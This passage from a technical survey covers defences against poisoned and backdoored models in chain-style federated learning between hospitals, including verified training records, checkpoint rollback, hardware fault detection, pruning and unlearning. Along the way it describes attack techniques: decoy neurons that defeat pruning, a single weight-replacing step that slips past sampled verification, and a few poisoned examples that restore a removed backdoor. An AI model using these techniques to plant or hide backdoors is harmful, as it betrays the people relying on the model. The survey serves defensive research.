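Comparing a client's submissions with its own earlier ones avoids some of the differences between hospitals. *FedRecover* (2022) describes an earlier method for parallel training. The server predicts each client's update from its previous ones and flags clients that repeatedly depart from the prediction. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) compares a client's model with its previous one, or with the last shared model if the previous one is too old. In a chain, these comparisons need several cycles, because in a single pass no client has an earlier submission.

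### Evidence that the stated training took place

A client could instead prove that its weights came from the training it claims to have done. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that produces a signed record of every training step. For each step, the record includes:

- a fingerprint of the weights and optimiser state before the step;
- a hash of the batch of data;
- a fingerprint of the weights and optimiser state after the step.

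The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, so the trainer can't edit the weights in between without being detected. After the trainer has committed to a step, the system decides at random whether to repeat it and compare the results, so the trainer can't know in advance which steps will be checked.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, repeating 1 per cent of the steps. For the largest model, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The system detected undeclared data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every altered model they report.

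These were single training runs, not chains, and the difference matters because visits in a chain can be short. If a client cheats in $k$ steps and the system repeats each step with probability $p$, the chance that it repeats at least one dishonest step is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.01$, this chance is 99 per cent for 500 dishonest steps. A hospital with 4,000 photographs, training in batches of 32, takes only 125 steps per epoch. If it adds undeclared photographs to every step, the chance is 72 per cent. If it behaves honestly except for one false step in which it replaces all the weights, the chance is 1 per cent. The fingerprints don't reveal the replacement, because the next step does start from the replaced weights. To catch this reliably, a chain would have to repeat most or all of the steps, which could almost double the computation.

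The record also can't show that the declared data were good. If Hospital 3 swaps the labels "healthy" and "diseased" and declares the swapped labels, every repeated step gives the same result and the record is valid. The tested version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate or alter it. Finally, the record lets a verifier check whether training used a particular piece of text, which could breach confidentiality if the text is a patient record.

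### Which checkpoints to keep

All these checks can miss contamination, so a group may discover it only several turns later. Suppose nine clients train in a chain, and each checkpoint has the number of the client that produced it. Client 3 contaminates the model, but the group finds out only after Client 9 has trained.

If the group kept only the three newest checkpoints, 7, 8 and 9, it has no clean copy and must start again from the beginning, because all three build on checkpoint 3. If it kept 2, 6, 8 and 9, it can restart from checkpoint 2 and repeat the six honest turns of Clients 4 to 9. The table also shows what happens if Client 5 or Client 8 is at fault. In every case, the group leaves the faulty client out when it repeats the training.

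| Checkpoints kept | Client 3 at fault | Client 5 at fault | Client 8 at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | Start again, repeat 8 honest turns | Start again, repeat 8 | Restart from 7, repeat 1 |
| 2, 6, 8, 9 | Restart from 2, repeat 6 | Restart from 2, repeat 6 | Restart from 6, repeat 2 |
| All nine | Restart from 2, repeat 6 | Restart from 4, repeat 4 | Restart from 7, repeat 1 |

Keeping every checkpoint doesn't help in the first case, because Clients 4 to 9 all trained on contaminated weights. The group could have saved that work only by finding the problem sooner, since each extra turn before discovery adds one honest turn to repeat. Storage matters in the second case, where the group must repeat two extra turns because checkpoint 4 is missing.

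The group can space old checkpoints further apart than recent ones. One workable rule is to keep the two latest checkpoints whose numbers are multiples of 1, the two latest multiples of 2, the two latest multiples of 4, and so on, counting the starting model as number 0. After 1,000 turns, the group would hold 11 models: 0, 512, 768, 896, 960, 976, 992, 996, 998, 999 and 1,000. If Client 990 turned out to be malicious, the group would restart from model 976 instead of 989. Under this rule, the group always goes back less than four times as far as it would with a complete archive.

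Small models don't require saving space this way. A classifier with 11.2 million weights takes up about 45 megabytes, or 134 with the state of Adam, a common optimiser that keeps two running averages for each weight. A thousand such checkpoints would fit on a laptop. The same kind of checkpoint for a language model with 1 billion weights takes about 12 gigabytes, so a thousand take 12 terabytes. Keeping every checkpoint also creates a privacy risk, because the difference between two consecutive checkpoints is one hospital's update, and anyone with access could search that update for traces of patients' data.

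Rolling back discards much more work when training is cyclic. If the malicious client is third of five and the others identify it after five cycles, the last checkpoint certain to be clean comes just before its first turn, and returning to it discards 18 honest turns. The attacker might have behaved honestly in the early cycles, but the group would need evidence of that before trusting a later checkpoint.

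Malicious clients can also abuse rollback. An attacker who falsely accuses Client 3 after Client 9 has trained can make the group throw away seven turns of good work.

### Why later checkpoints are suspect

The six honest clients that trained after checkpoint 3 could repair only errors that affected their own losses. Checkpoint 9 may therefore look much better than checkpoint 3 but still contain other errors, so the group should treat every descendant of checkpoint 3 as suspect until it has a test for the particular kind of damage.

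If the clients pass the optimiser's state along with the weights, a rollback must restore both. Adam's running average of squared gradients typically keeps 99.9 per cent of its old value at each step. If the group restored only the weights, 37 per cent of a bad client's contribution to that average would remain after 1,000 steps.

If the group kept checkpoints 2 and 3, it knows exactly how Client 3 changed the weights, so it could try subtracting that change from checkpoint 9 instead of repeating six turns. The table estimates the result using the earlier formula for how errors carry forward, again assuming ten steps per client and a learning rate of 0.1.

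| Curvature | Client 3's change still present in checkpoint 9 | Left after subtracting the original change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | −99.8% |
| 0.01 | 94% | −6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Subtraction removes the damage that honest training cannot repair. Where honest training had already repaired the damage, subtraction introduces an error in the opposite direction, but a few more honest turns would repair that too. In theory, this takes much less work than a rollback, but the formula is unreliable if Client 3's change was large.

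*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes another way to save work, designed for parallel training. The server stores information from selected rounds. Once it knows which clients were malicious, it estimates their influence on each stored model and returns to the latest one where that influence is below a threshold. The group then repeats less training than returning to a completely clean model would require. This makes sense for attacks whose damage is proportional to their influence, but a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights.

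FedRecover uses stored updates to estimate what the honest clients would have sent, so they don't have to repeat all their training. Its accuracy depends on the curvature estimates. When the researchers used the same curvature estimate for every client, the recovered model could be little better than guessing. The approach would be riskier in a chain, because an error in the estimate for Client 4 would change the starting point for Client 5 and every later client.

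### Hardware that makes silent mistakes

The client at fault may not know anything is wrong, because hardware can produce a wrong result without raising an alarm. This is called silent data corruption. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini.

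The researchers obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model with the same settings. Healthy machines always produced exactly the same results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

The faults varied greatly. On the worst machine, almost 3 per cent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong on average, while three machines made no errors in that test. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large or too small. Even so, the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size.

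During training from scratch, the weights of the faulty and healthy machines drifted steadily apart, but their losses were almost identical, so a group that watched only the loss would have noticed nothing. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, after which its model quickly diverged.

In most cases the drift did little harm. The researchers fine-tuned an existing language model on several sets of questions, including CosmosQA, a reading test. The healthy machine's model answered 90.8 per cent of the CosmosQA questions correctly, and most of the faulty machines' models did about as well. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently.

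The exception was a model that scored zero, whose loss jumped near the end of training, with no time to recover. The loss also jumped on two other machines, but in the middle of training, and those models recovered and scored 90.3 per cent.

Hashes and signatures would not reveal a faulty processor at a hospital, because the hospital would hash the damaged weights correctly and sign them in good faith. Checking a record of the training might not reveal the fault either, if the same processor reran the calculation and repeated the mistake. Researchers tried a standard arithmetic check for matrix multiplication, but it did not detect such errors reliably. They conclude that repeating calculations on other hardware may be the best solution.

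### How SCOUT decides that a checkpoint is safe

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) applies this idea to large clusters that train language models. These clusters usually have several groups of processors that do the same work on different data. From time to time, SCOUT gives matching processors identical inputs, has them repeat part of the training calculation, and compares short fingerprints of the results. If a strict majority agrees, SCOUT reports the processors that differ. With only two matching processors, it can detect a disagreement but can't identify which one is wrong.

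A small sample keeps the cost low. If a model has 50 similar layers and SCOUT tests one of them with three inputs every 20 steps, Wang estimates the extra work at

$$\frac{3}{20\times 50}=0.3\%$$

A checkpoint is safe to restore only if the calculations behind it were correct. For most models, SCOUT accepts any checkpoint that it saves after a successful test. Mixture-of-experts models are harder, because they send different pieces of text through different parts of the network. One test can't cover all the resulting calculations, so SCOUT works through a list of $K$ tests and keeps three kinds of checkpoint:

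- **Latest** is the newest complete copy, held in memory.
- **Candidate** is a copy on disk that is still waiting for a full set of tests.
- **Verified** is a copy that has passed.

Suppose there are four tests and SCOUT runs one every 20 steps. At step 80, after all four have passed, SCOUT saves the latest checkpoint as the candidate. That checkpoint isn't verified yet, because a processor might have failed just after its own test, at step 30 for example, and corrupted the weights before step 80. SCOUT therefore runs all four tests again. If they pass, it promotes the candidate to verified at step 160 and saves a new candidate. If a test then reveals corruption at step 240, SCOUT goes back to the checkpoint from step 80 and loses 160 steps. More frequent tests would reduce the number of lost steps but require more computation.

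SCOUT doesn't always go back so far. It uses the latest checkpoint if a processor is merely slow. If training freezes, SCOUT runs the whole list of tests and uses the latest checkpoint only if they all pass. It goes back to the verified checkpoint if it finds corruption or can't reach one of the machines.

Wang tested SCOUT on up to 16 processors in two computers, with software-injected faults. SCOUT located all 344 numerical errors in one set of tests and raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. In the recovery tests, it excluded every contaminated checkpoint and restored the earlier state bit for bit. In one example with two tests on the list, it saved a candidate checkpoint at step 2, verified it at step 4, detected an error introduced at step 5, and returned to step 2.

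These results show that the mechanism works for the faults Wang introduced. Wang did not test it on processors with real defects or measure how much work it would lose in a full-sized cluster. The mechanism would miss an error that doesn't recur during a test, or one that most of the matching processors share.

SCOUT also assumes that every processor reports its results honestly. This is reasonable because one operator controls the whole cluster, but Wang notes that the method does not provide agreement among participants that behave arbitrarily. Hospitals in a chain also can't repeat one another's calculations, because they can't share their data. Each hospital could still repeat some of its own steps on a second machine before handing over the model. This would protect the others from errors caused by its faulty hardware, but not from a hospital that is dishonest.

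### Replacing a suspect model

In parallel training, the server can drop a suspicious model and carry on with the rest. FLANDERS, the method that Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, propose, decides which models to drop by predicting what each client will send. The server arranges the clients' models from one round as the columns of a matrix $\Theta_{t-1}$ and predicts the next round's models as

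$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}B$$

It fits the matrices $A$ and $B$ to earlier rounds. To keep the calculation manageable, the experiments used a random sample of 500 weights from each model. A client's suspicion score is the squared distance between its model and the predicted one. If the client wasn't in the previous round, the server measures the distance from the current shared model instead. The server then averages only the $k$ models with the lowest scores.

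FLANDERS uses replacement models only in the history it uses to make predictions. Suppose a client sent 1.00 for some weight last round, the server predicts 0.98 for this round, and the client sends 1.50. The server leaves 1.50 out of the average and, in the history, replaces it with either the client's previous value or the shared model's value. If the server recorded 1.50, the client could send 1.52 in the next round and appear consistent.

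Gabrielli and colleagues tested FLANDERS with 100 clients and four attacks that aim to reduce the model's overall performance. When 80 clients were malicious, too many for any defence that relies on a majority of clients, it identified all of them in every test. On handwritten digits, accuracy under these attacks was 75 to 84 per cent, compared with 11 to 21 per cent with plain averaging.

With only 20 malicious clients, FLANDERS again identified all of them under three of the attacks. Under the fourth, it found 13 per cent of them on the digits, which is worse than picking clients at random, and accuracy was no better than with plain averaging. That attack calculates how far it can push the average, and Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that it pushes too far when most of the clients are malicious.

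The results may also depend on information that a real server wouldn't have. In every reported detection test, FLANDERS's precision (the share of flagged clients that were malicious) equals its recall (the share of malicious clients that were flagged). These can be equal only if the server flagged exactly as many clients as were malicious, so the experiments seem to have set $k$ to the true number of honest clients. Yet the paper claims as one of the method's advantages that the server doesn't need to know that number.

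### What would have to change in a chain

A chain has no other models to average, so if Client 3's model is rejected, Client 4 needs a different one. The natural replacement is checkpoint 2, the model that Client 3 received. Using it rolls training back one turn and discards only Client 3's work. Someone must therefore keep checkpoint 2 until Client 4 or a trusted party has examined checkpoint 3.

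The prediction would also have to change. Clients in a chain start from different weights, so predicting how Client 3 will change the weights would make more sense than predicting the weights themselves. The predictor would have only one example per cycle to learn from. The server receives one model at a time, so it couldn't rank clients and keep the best $k$, and would need a fixed limit for an acceptable score instead.

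Setting that limit is difficult because false alarms do more harm in a chain. When a system averages updates from 100 honest clients, wrongly excluding one loses 1 per cent of that round's contributions. In a chain, wrongly rejecting a hospital's checkpoint discards all the training from its turn, and a hospital with unusual patients may be rejected in every cycle.

Most tests of rollback have used parallel training or a single operator's cluster. The closest test in sequential training is SafeSplit, a split-learning system by Rieger and colleagues. After each client's turn, the server examines how its own layers have changed and, if it detects signs of a backdoor, returns to a recent checkpoint that it classifies as harmless. They report that this was effective against backdoors and preserved the model's accuracy. SafeSplit relies on a server, which an ordinary chain doesn't have. It also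 checks for problems after every turn, so it doesn't show how well a group would recover if six honest clients had already trained from the damaged model.

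## Removing contamination by pruning weights

A group can't roll back if it kept no clean checkpoint. Even if it kept one, there may be too many turns to repeat, or some of the hospitals may have left. In either case, the group could try to repair its current model instead. Weight pruning sets selected weights, or all the weights of selected neurons, to zero and keeps the rest of the model, whereas branch pruning discards whole models, along with everything later clients' training added to them. Researchers use "unlearning" to mean any method that removes the influence of particular data or clients from a trained model.

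### Neurons that ordinary inputs don't use

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed a repair for users who pay someone else to train a model and don't trust the result. Like Client 4, these users have a finished model, some clean data and no second model for comparison.

Backdoors often rely on neurons that output zero for ordinary inputs. Suppose one neuron in the retinal classifier responds only to the white square. Hospital 4's photographs never activate it, so they produce no gradient for its weights. Fine-pruning removes such neurons directly:

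1. The user runs clean examples through the model and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that detect patterns.
2. The user removes the neuron with the lowest average, measures clean accuracy, and repeats.
3. The user stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 4 per cent.
4. The user trains the pruned model briefly on clean examples, which is the fine-tuning step.

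In tests on faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, attack success fell sharply once 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's neurons were pruned. Users don't know the trigger, so they can't see this drop and have to keep pruning until clean accuracy falls.

An attacker who expects pruning can remove the idle neurons, train the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then put the idle neurons back as decoys. The user's pruning then removes the decoys first. On the face-recognition model, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had dropped below 23 per cent. But the backdoor shares neurons with normal behaviour, so fine-tuning on clean examples produces gradients for those neurons and can change them. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

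| Task | Attacker expects pruning | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Yes | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | No | 77 | 43.5 | 2 |
| Spoken digits | Yes | 78 | 52 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | No | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Yes | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and took minutes, while training a large network from scratch could take days. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the traffic-sign attack, which partly explains the high success rates that remain after fine-pruning.

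Training by honest clients in a chain already resembles the "fine-tuning only" column, so the last column suggests what pruning could add. A client can also prune without any records of earlier training. However, Hospital 4 could remove neurons that are idle on its own photographs but recognise a rare condition seen only at Hospital 1. The hospitals could combine their measurements and remove only neurons that are idle everywhere, but a malicious client could then protect its backdoor by reporting high outputs for the neurons involved.

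Against later attacks, fine-tuning doesn't always solve the problem of shared neurons. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four newer pruning methods on CIFAR-10 photographs, giving each method 5 per cent of the clean training data. One of them, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), cut the success of a simple patch trigger from 99.7 to 0.2 per cent. But ANP left attack success at 97.5 per cent against Narcissus, an attack that altered only 25 of the 50,000 training images (0.05 per cent), all from the target class, and left their labels correct. Two of the other methods did no better. The fourth reduced attack success to 53 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 91 to 73 per cent. They attribute these failures to the overlap between the features of clean and poisoned images.

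### How FedUP chooses weights

If a group knows which clients are malicious, it can look for the weights that those clients changed. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, do this for parallel training. Their method depends on a separate detector to identify the malicious clients, and more than half of the clients must be honest. The server needs every client's model from the latest round and the shared model from which that round began. It then follows these steps:

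1. It averages the malicious clients' models and, separately, the honest clients' models.
2. It calculates the squared difference between the two averages for each weight.
3. It multiplies this difference by the size of the weight in the previous shared model, because larger weights tend to affect the output more.
4. In each fully connected or convolutional layer, it selects a fixed share of the weights with the highest scores.
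5. It sets those weights to zero in the honest clients' average.
6. The honest clients train the result for a few more rounds to recover lost accuracy.

The score for weight $j$ is

$$s_j=\left(\bar w_j^{\text{mal}}-\bar w_j^{\text{hon}}\right)^2\left|w_j^{\text{old}}\right|$$

The paper's pseudocode omits the absolute value, so it would rank every negative weight last, but the paper's text describes selecting weights of high magnitude. Suppose one weight was 0.80 in the old model and now averages 0.80 among honest clients and 1.00 among malicious ones. Its score is 0.032. A second weight was 0.05 and now averages 0.05 among honest clients and 0.35 among malicious ones. The malicious clients changed the second weight more, but its score is 0.0045, so FedUP would prune the first weight before the second.

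The share of weights to prune depends on how similar the honest clients' data are. With similar data, malicious changes stand out and the model recovers easily, so the server can prune more. In Romandini and colleagues' experiments, the best shares were 10 to 12 per cent for similar data and 3 to 6 per cent for uneven data. They report results for the best share in each case, which a real server could not identify without knowing the attacker's data, but they say that slightly different shares made little difference.

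### Results against retraining

The experiments used 5, 10 or 20 clients, with 30 per cent to just under half of them malicious. In the backdoor attack, malicious clients put a small white square in the corner of 10 per cent of their CIFAR-10 images. In the other attack, they swapped 10 per cent of their labels in CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The table shows the cases with nine malicious clients out of 20. "Attack success" is the model's percentage accuracy on the malicious data. The arrows show the change from before FedUP to after recovery.

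| Attack and images | Clients' data | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success after retraining | Recovery rounds | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Similar | 75 → 74 | 93 → 3 | 2 | 3 | 37 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 73 → 71 | 90 → 3 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| Swapped labels, CIFAR-10 | Similar | 79 → 79 | 42 → 4 | 5 | 2 | 67 |
| Swapped labels, CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 79 → 79 | 29 → 8 | 7 | 2 | 66 |
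| Swapped labels, clothing | Similar | 83 → 82 | 69 → 6 | 5 | 1 | 35 |
| Swapped labels, clothing | Uneven | 89 → 88 | 24 → 6 | 5 | 2 | 41 |

Across all 30 set-ups, recovery took one to four rounds and retraining took 19 to 75. The paper proposes an upper limit on the number of recovery rounds, which is the number of retraining rounds multiplied by the share of weights pruned, rounded up. It states that this limit always held, but one set-up needed four rounds when the limit was three.

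Pruning the malicious clients' largest weights removed the backdoor, but recovery usually took eight to ten rounds because many of those weights also mattered to honest clients. Pruning the same share of weights at random helped a little. When the group excluded the malicious clients without pruning, ten further rounds of honest training weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it.

Wrongly excluding one honest client did limited damage. In a group of ten clients with similar data, four of them malicious, overall accuracy stayed at 76 per cent, but accuracy on the excluded client's own data fell from 99 to 86 per cent. A hospital with the only examples of a rare condition could lose much more. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation (2026)* warns that overall clean accuracy doesn't show how well a repair preserves each class, so the hospitals should test every diagnosis separately.

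These results assume that the detector has found the attackers and that they attacked in the latest round. If they behave honestly in that round, their models may no longer reveal which weights carry the backdoor. The paper also presents a theorem that FedUP removes malicious influence whenever most clients are honest, but the argument assumes that the weights with the largest differences contain that influence. An attacker who knows the scoring rule could try to put the backdoor in other weights.

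### Why the comparison changes in a chain

FedUP can compare honest and malicious models because they start from the same weights. In a chain, Client 4 starts from Client 3's contaminated model, so its changes include repairs to the damage. Suppose Client 3 raises one weight by 0.5 and Client 4 lowers it by 0.4. The squared difference between their changes is 0.81. Client 3 also raises a backdoor weight by 0.5, which Client 4 doesn't change because its data don't contain the trigger, so the squared difference is only 0.25. If the two weights are equal in size, FedUP's score would rank the mostly repaired weight above the backdoor weight.

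Later training can also spread an error to other weights, as Client B's did in the earlier two-weight example. A list of the weights that the malicious client changed would then omit some of the damaged ones.

The group could recreate FedUP's comparison by having several honest clients train separately from checkpoint 2, the model that Client 3 received. Three hospitals could do this in the time of one turn, and the group could then compare their models with checkpoint 3. The group would still have to prune checkpoint 9, where the error might have spread. But a group that has checkpoint 2 can also roll back to it, so pruning would only help it keep the work from the later honest turns.

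For this kind of repair, each client would need to keep:

- the weights it received and the weights it handed over, with signatures that identify both clients;
- its place in the order and its training settings;
- its own data and the order of its batches, so that it can repeat its turn.

FedUP stores only one round of updates. In a test with ten honest clients, it needed 2.7 megabytes of storage, compared with 54 for FedEraser, which keeps the history of updates. A chain would need the longer history because a fault may go unnoticed for many turns. *Federated Unlearning (2024)*, a survey, notes that linking stored updates to particular clients creates a privacy risk.

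False accusations are another problem, since each one could start a round of pruning and recovery. FedUP sets a minimum interval between repairs, for example ten rounds, and removes all newly detected clients together. A chain could do the same, but honest clients would keep building on a suspect model while they waited.

### Passing a correction down the chain

In *BlockFUL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) designed an unlearning method for models that clients build from one another's models. An archive stores all past models, and each model has a list of the models it came from. When a client asks to remove some data, the system can either retrain every descendant model in order or calculate one correction and apply it to all of them.

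The correction shrinks each time a descendant averages several parent models. In a plain chain, each model has only one parent, so every descendant would receive the full correction. This would overcorrect wherever honest training had already repaired the damage, as would subtracting Client 3's original change from checkpoint 9.

In tests that removed one class of CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the remaining classes averaged 92.8 per cent after retraining but only 51.1 per cent after the correction. With one network, the correction updated three models in 32 seconds, compared with 951 seconds for retraining. The tests measured accuracy on training images and assumed honest users, so they are better evidence of how much accuracy a fast correction loses than of how well it works against an attacker.

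*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning (2024)* offers a closer match to the way errors travel along a chain. It tracks how a training example affects each later step and stores a vector that approximately cancels the effect in the final model. A chain could apply the same idea to a client's whole turn. Let $c$ start as Client 3's change to the weights. At each later training step, the client then training would update it by

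$$c\leftarrow(I-\eta H_i)\,c$$

and the group would eventually subtract $c$ from checkpoint 9. Because $c$ would shrink wherever honest training repaired the damage, the subtraction wouldn't overshoot. Software can calculate $H_i c$ without storing the whole matrix $H_i$.

Nobody knows in advance which client will be malicious, so Client 9 would have to update eight vectors at every step, one for each earlier client and each as large as the model. If the group instead waited until it discovered the problem and then tracked only Client 3's change, the later clients would have to rerun their original steps, which would take at least as much computation as repeating their turns after a rollback. A later malicious client could also falsify the vector.

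Some other methods require the departing client's help. In *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning (2026)*, that client collects curvature information from the other clients, calculates a correction, adds random noise and broadcasts the result. A malicious client could broadcast a new backdoor instead.

A group can make removal easier by keeping clients' contributions separate from the start. In *Heterogeneous Decentralized Machine Unlearning with Seed Model Distillation (2023)*, each client keeps what it learns from each neighbour in a separate small model and combines the models' predictions. It can then remove a neighbour's contribution by deleting that neighbour's model.

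*Split Unlearning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar separation for split learning. Each client trains its layers alone, freezes them and sends their outputs to the server once. The server can later remove one client's influence by working only with that client, because it has stored the others' outputs. However, a malicious client might refuse to cooperate. Both designs also lose the defining feature of sequential training, because clients no longer train weights that others have changed.

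### Whether a removed backdoor returns

A low attack success rate after repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 images, including a few with the trigger and the attacker's label. In models repaired with ANP, attack success returned to about 82 per cent on average. It stayed low in models that had never contained the backdoor but received the same training, so the repaired models must have kept something that made relearning easy. Attack success also stayed low if the defender had repaired the models using the real trigger with correct labels.

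Min and colleagues found that the pruned models remained too close to the original backdoored model, so a little training could restore the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on ten attacks, using only one to five poisoned images and a few clean ones. The table gives average percentages. RNP is another pruning method, PAM is Min and colleagues' defence, and BI-BAU is the defence from Zhu and colleagues.

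| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success after repair | Attack success after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 97.0 | – |
| ANP | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 |
| RNP | 84.6 | 27.2 | 53.0 |
| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Real trigger with correct labels | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

Results varied widely around these averages. After ANP, the success rate of a simple patch backdoor rose only from 0.6 to 3.6 per cent. After RNP, the success rate of a backdoor whose trigger varies from image to image rose from 0.4 to 92.5 per cent. Even repair with the real trigger did not last against one attack, whose success rate rose from 2.6 to 70.8 per cent.

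BI-BAU treats ordinary training, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks learned in sequence. It generates examples meant to push the weights back along the path by which the backdoor entered, while disturbing ordinary behaviour as little as possible. It has to estimate this path because it assumes the defender has no clean model. In a chain with checkpoints 2 and 3, the defender would know the path exactly, though it would also include any useful knowledge Client 3 had added.

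Tests on larger models found the same weakness. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions (2026)* reports that 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore high attack success in a fine-pruned model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method, which removes whole directions in the space of weights, slowed the backdoor's return. *Suppression Is Not Erasure (2026)* examined a related repair on LoRA adapters, small sets of weights that people add to a large model to fine-tune it. After one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, attack success rose from 0 to 100 per cent, while adapters trained only on clean data stayed at 0.

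In cyclic training, a malicious client that stays in the cycle could therefore restore a pruned backdoor in a single turn, using very few images. Excluding that client is as important as repairing the model, but an undetected accomplice could still restore the backdoor after both. In all of these tests, the models were retrained on poisoned examples, so the results don't show that honest data would bring a backdoor back. Romandini and colleagues measured attack success after FedUP's recovery rounds but did not report a retuning test. A group of hospitals could run this test on a copy of its repaired model only if it knew the trigger.
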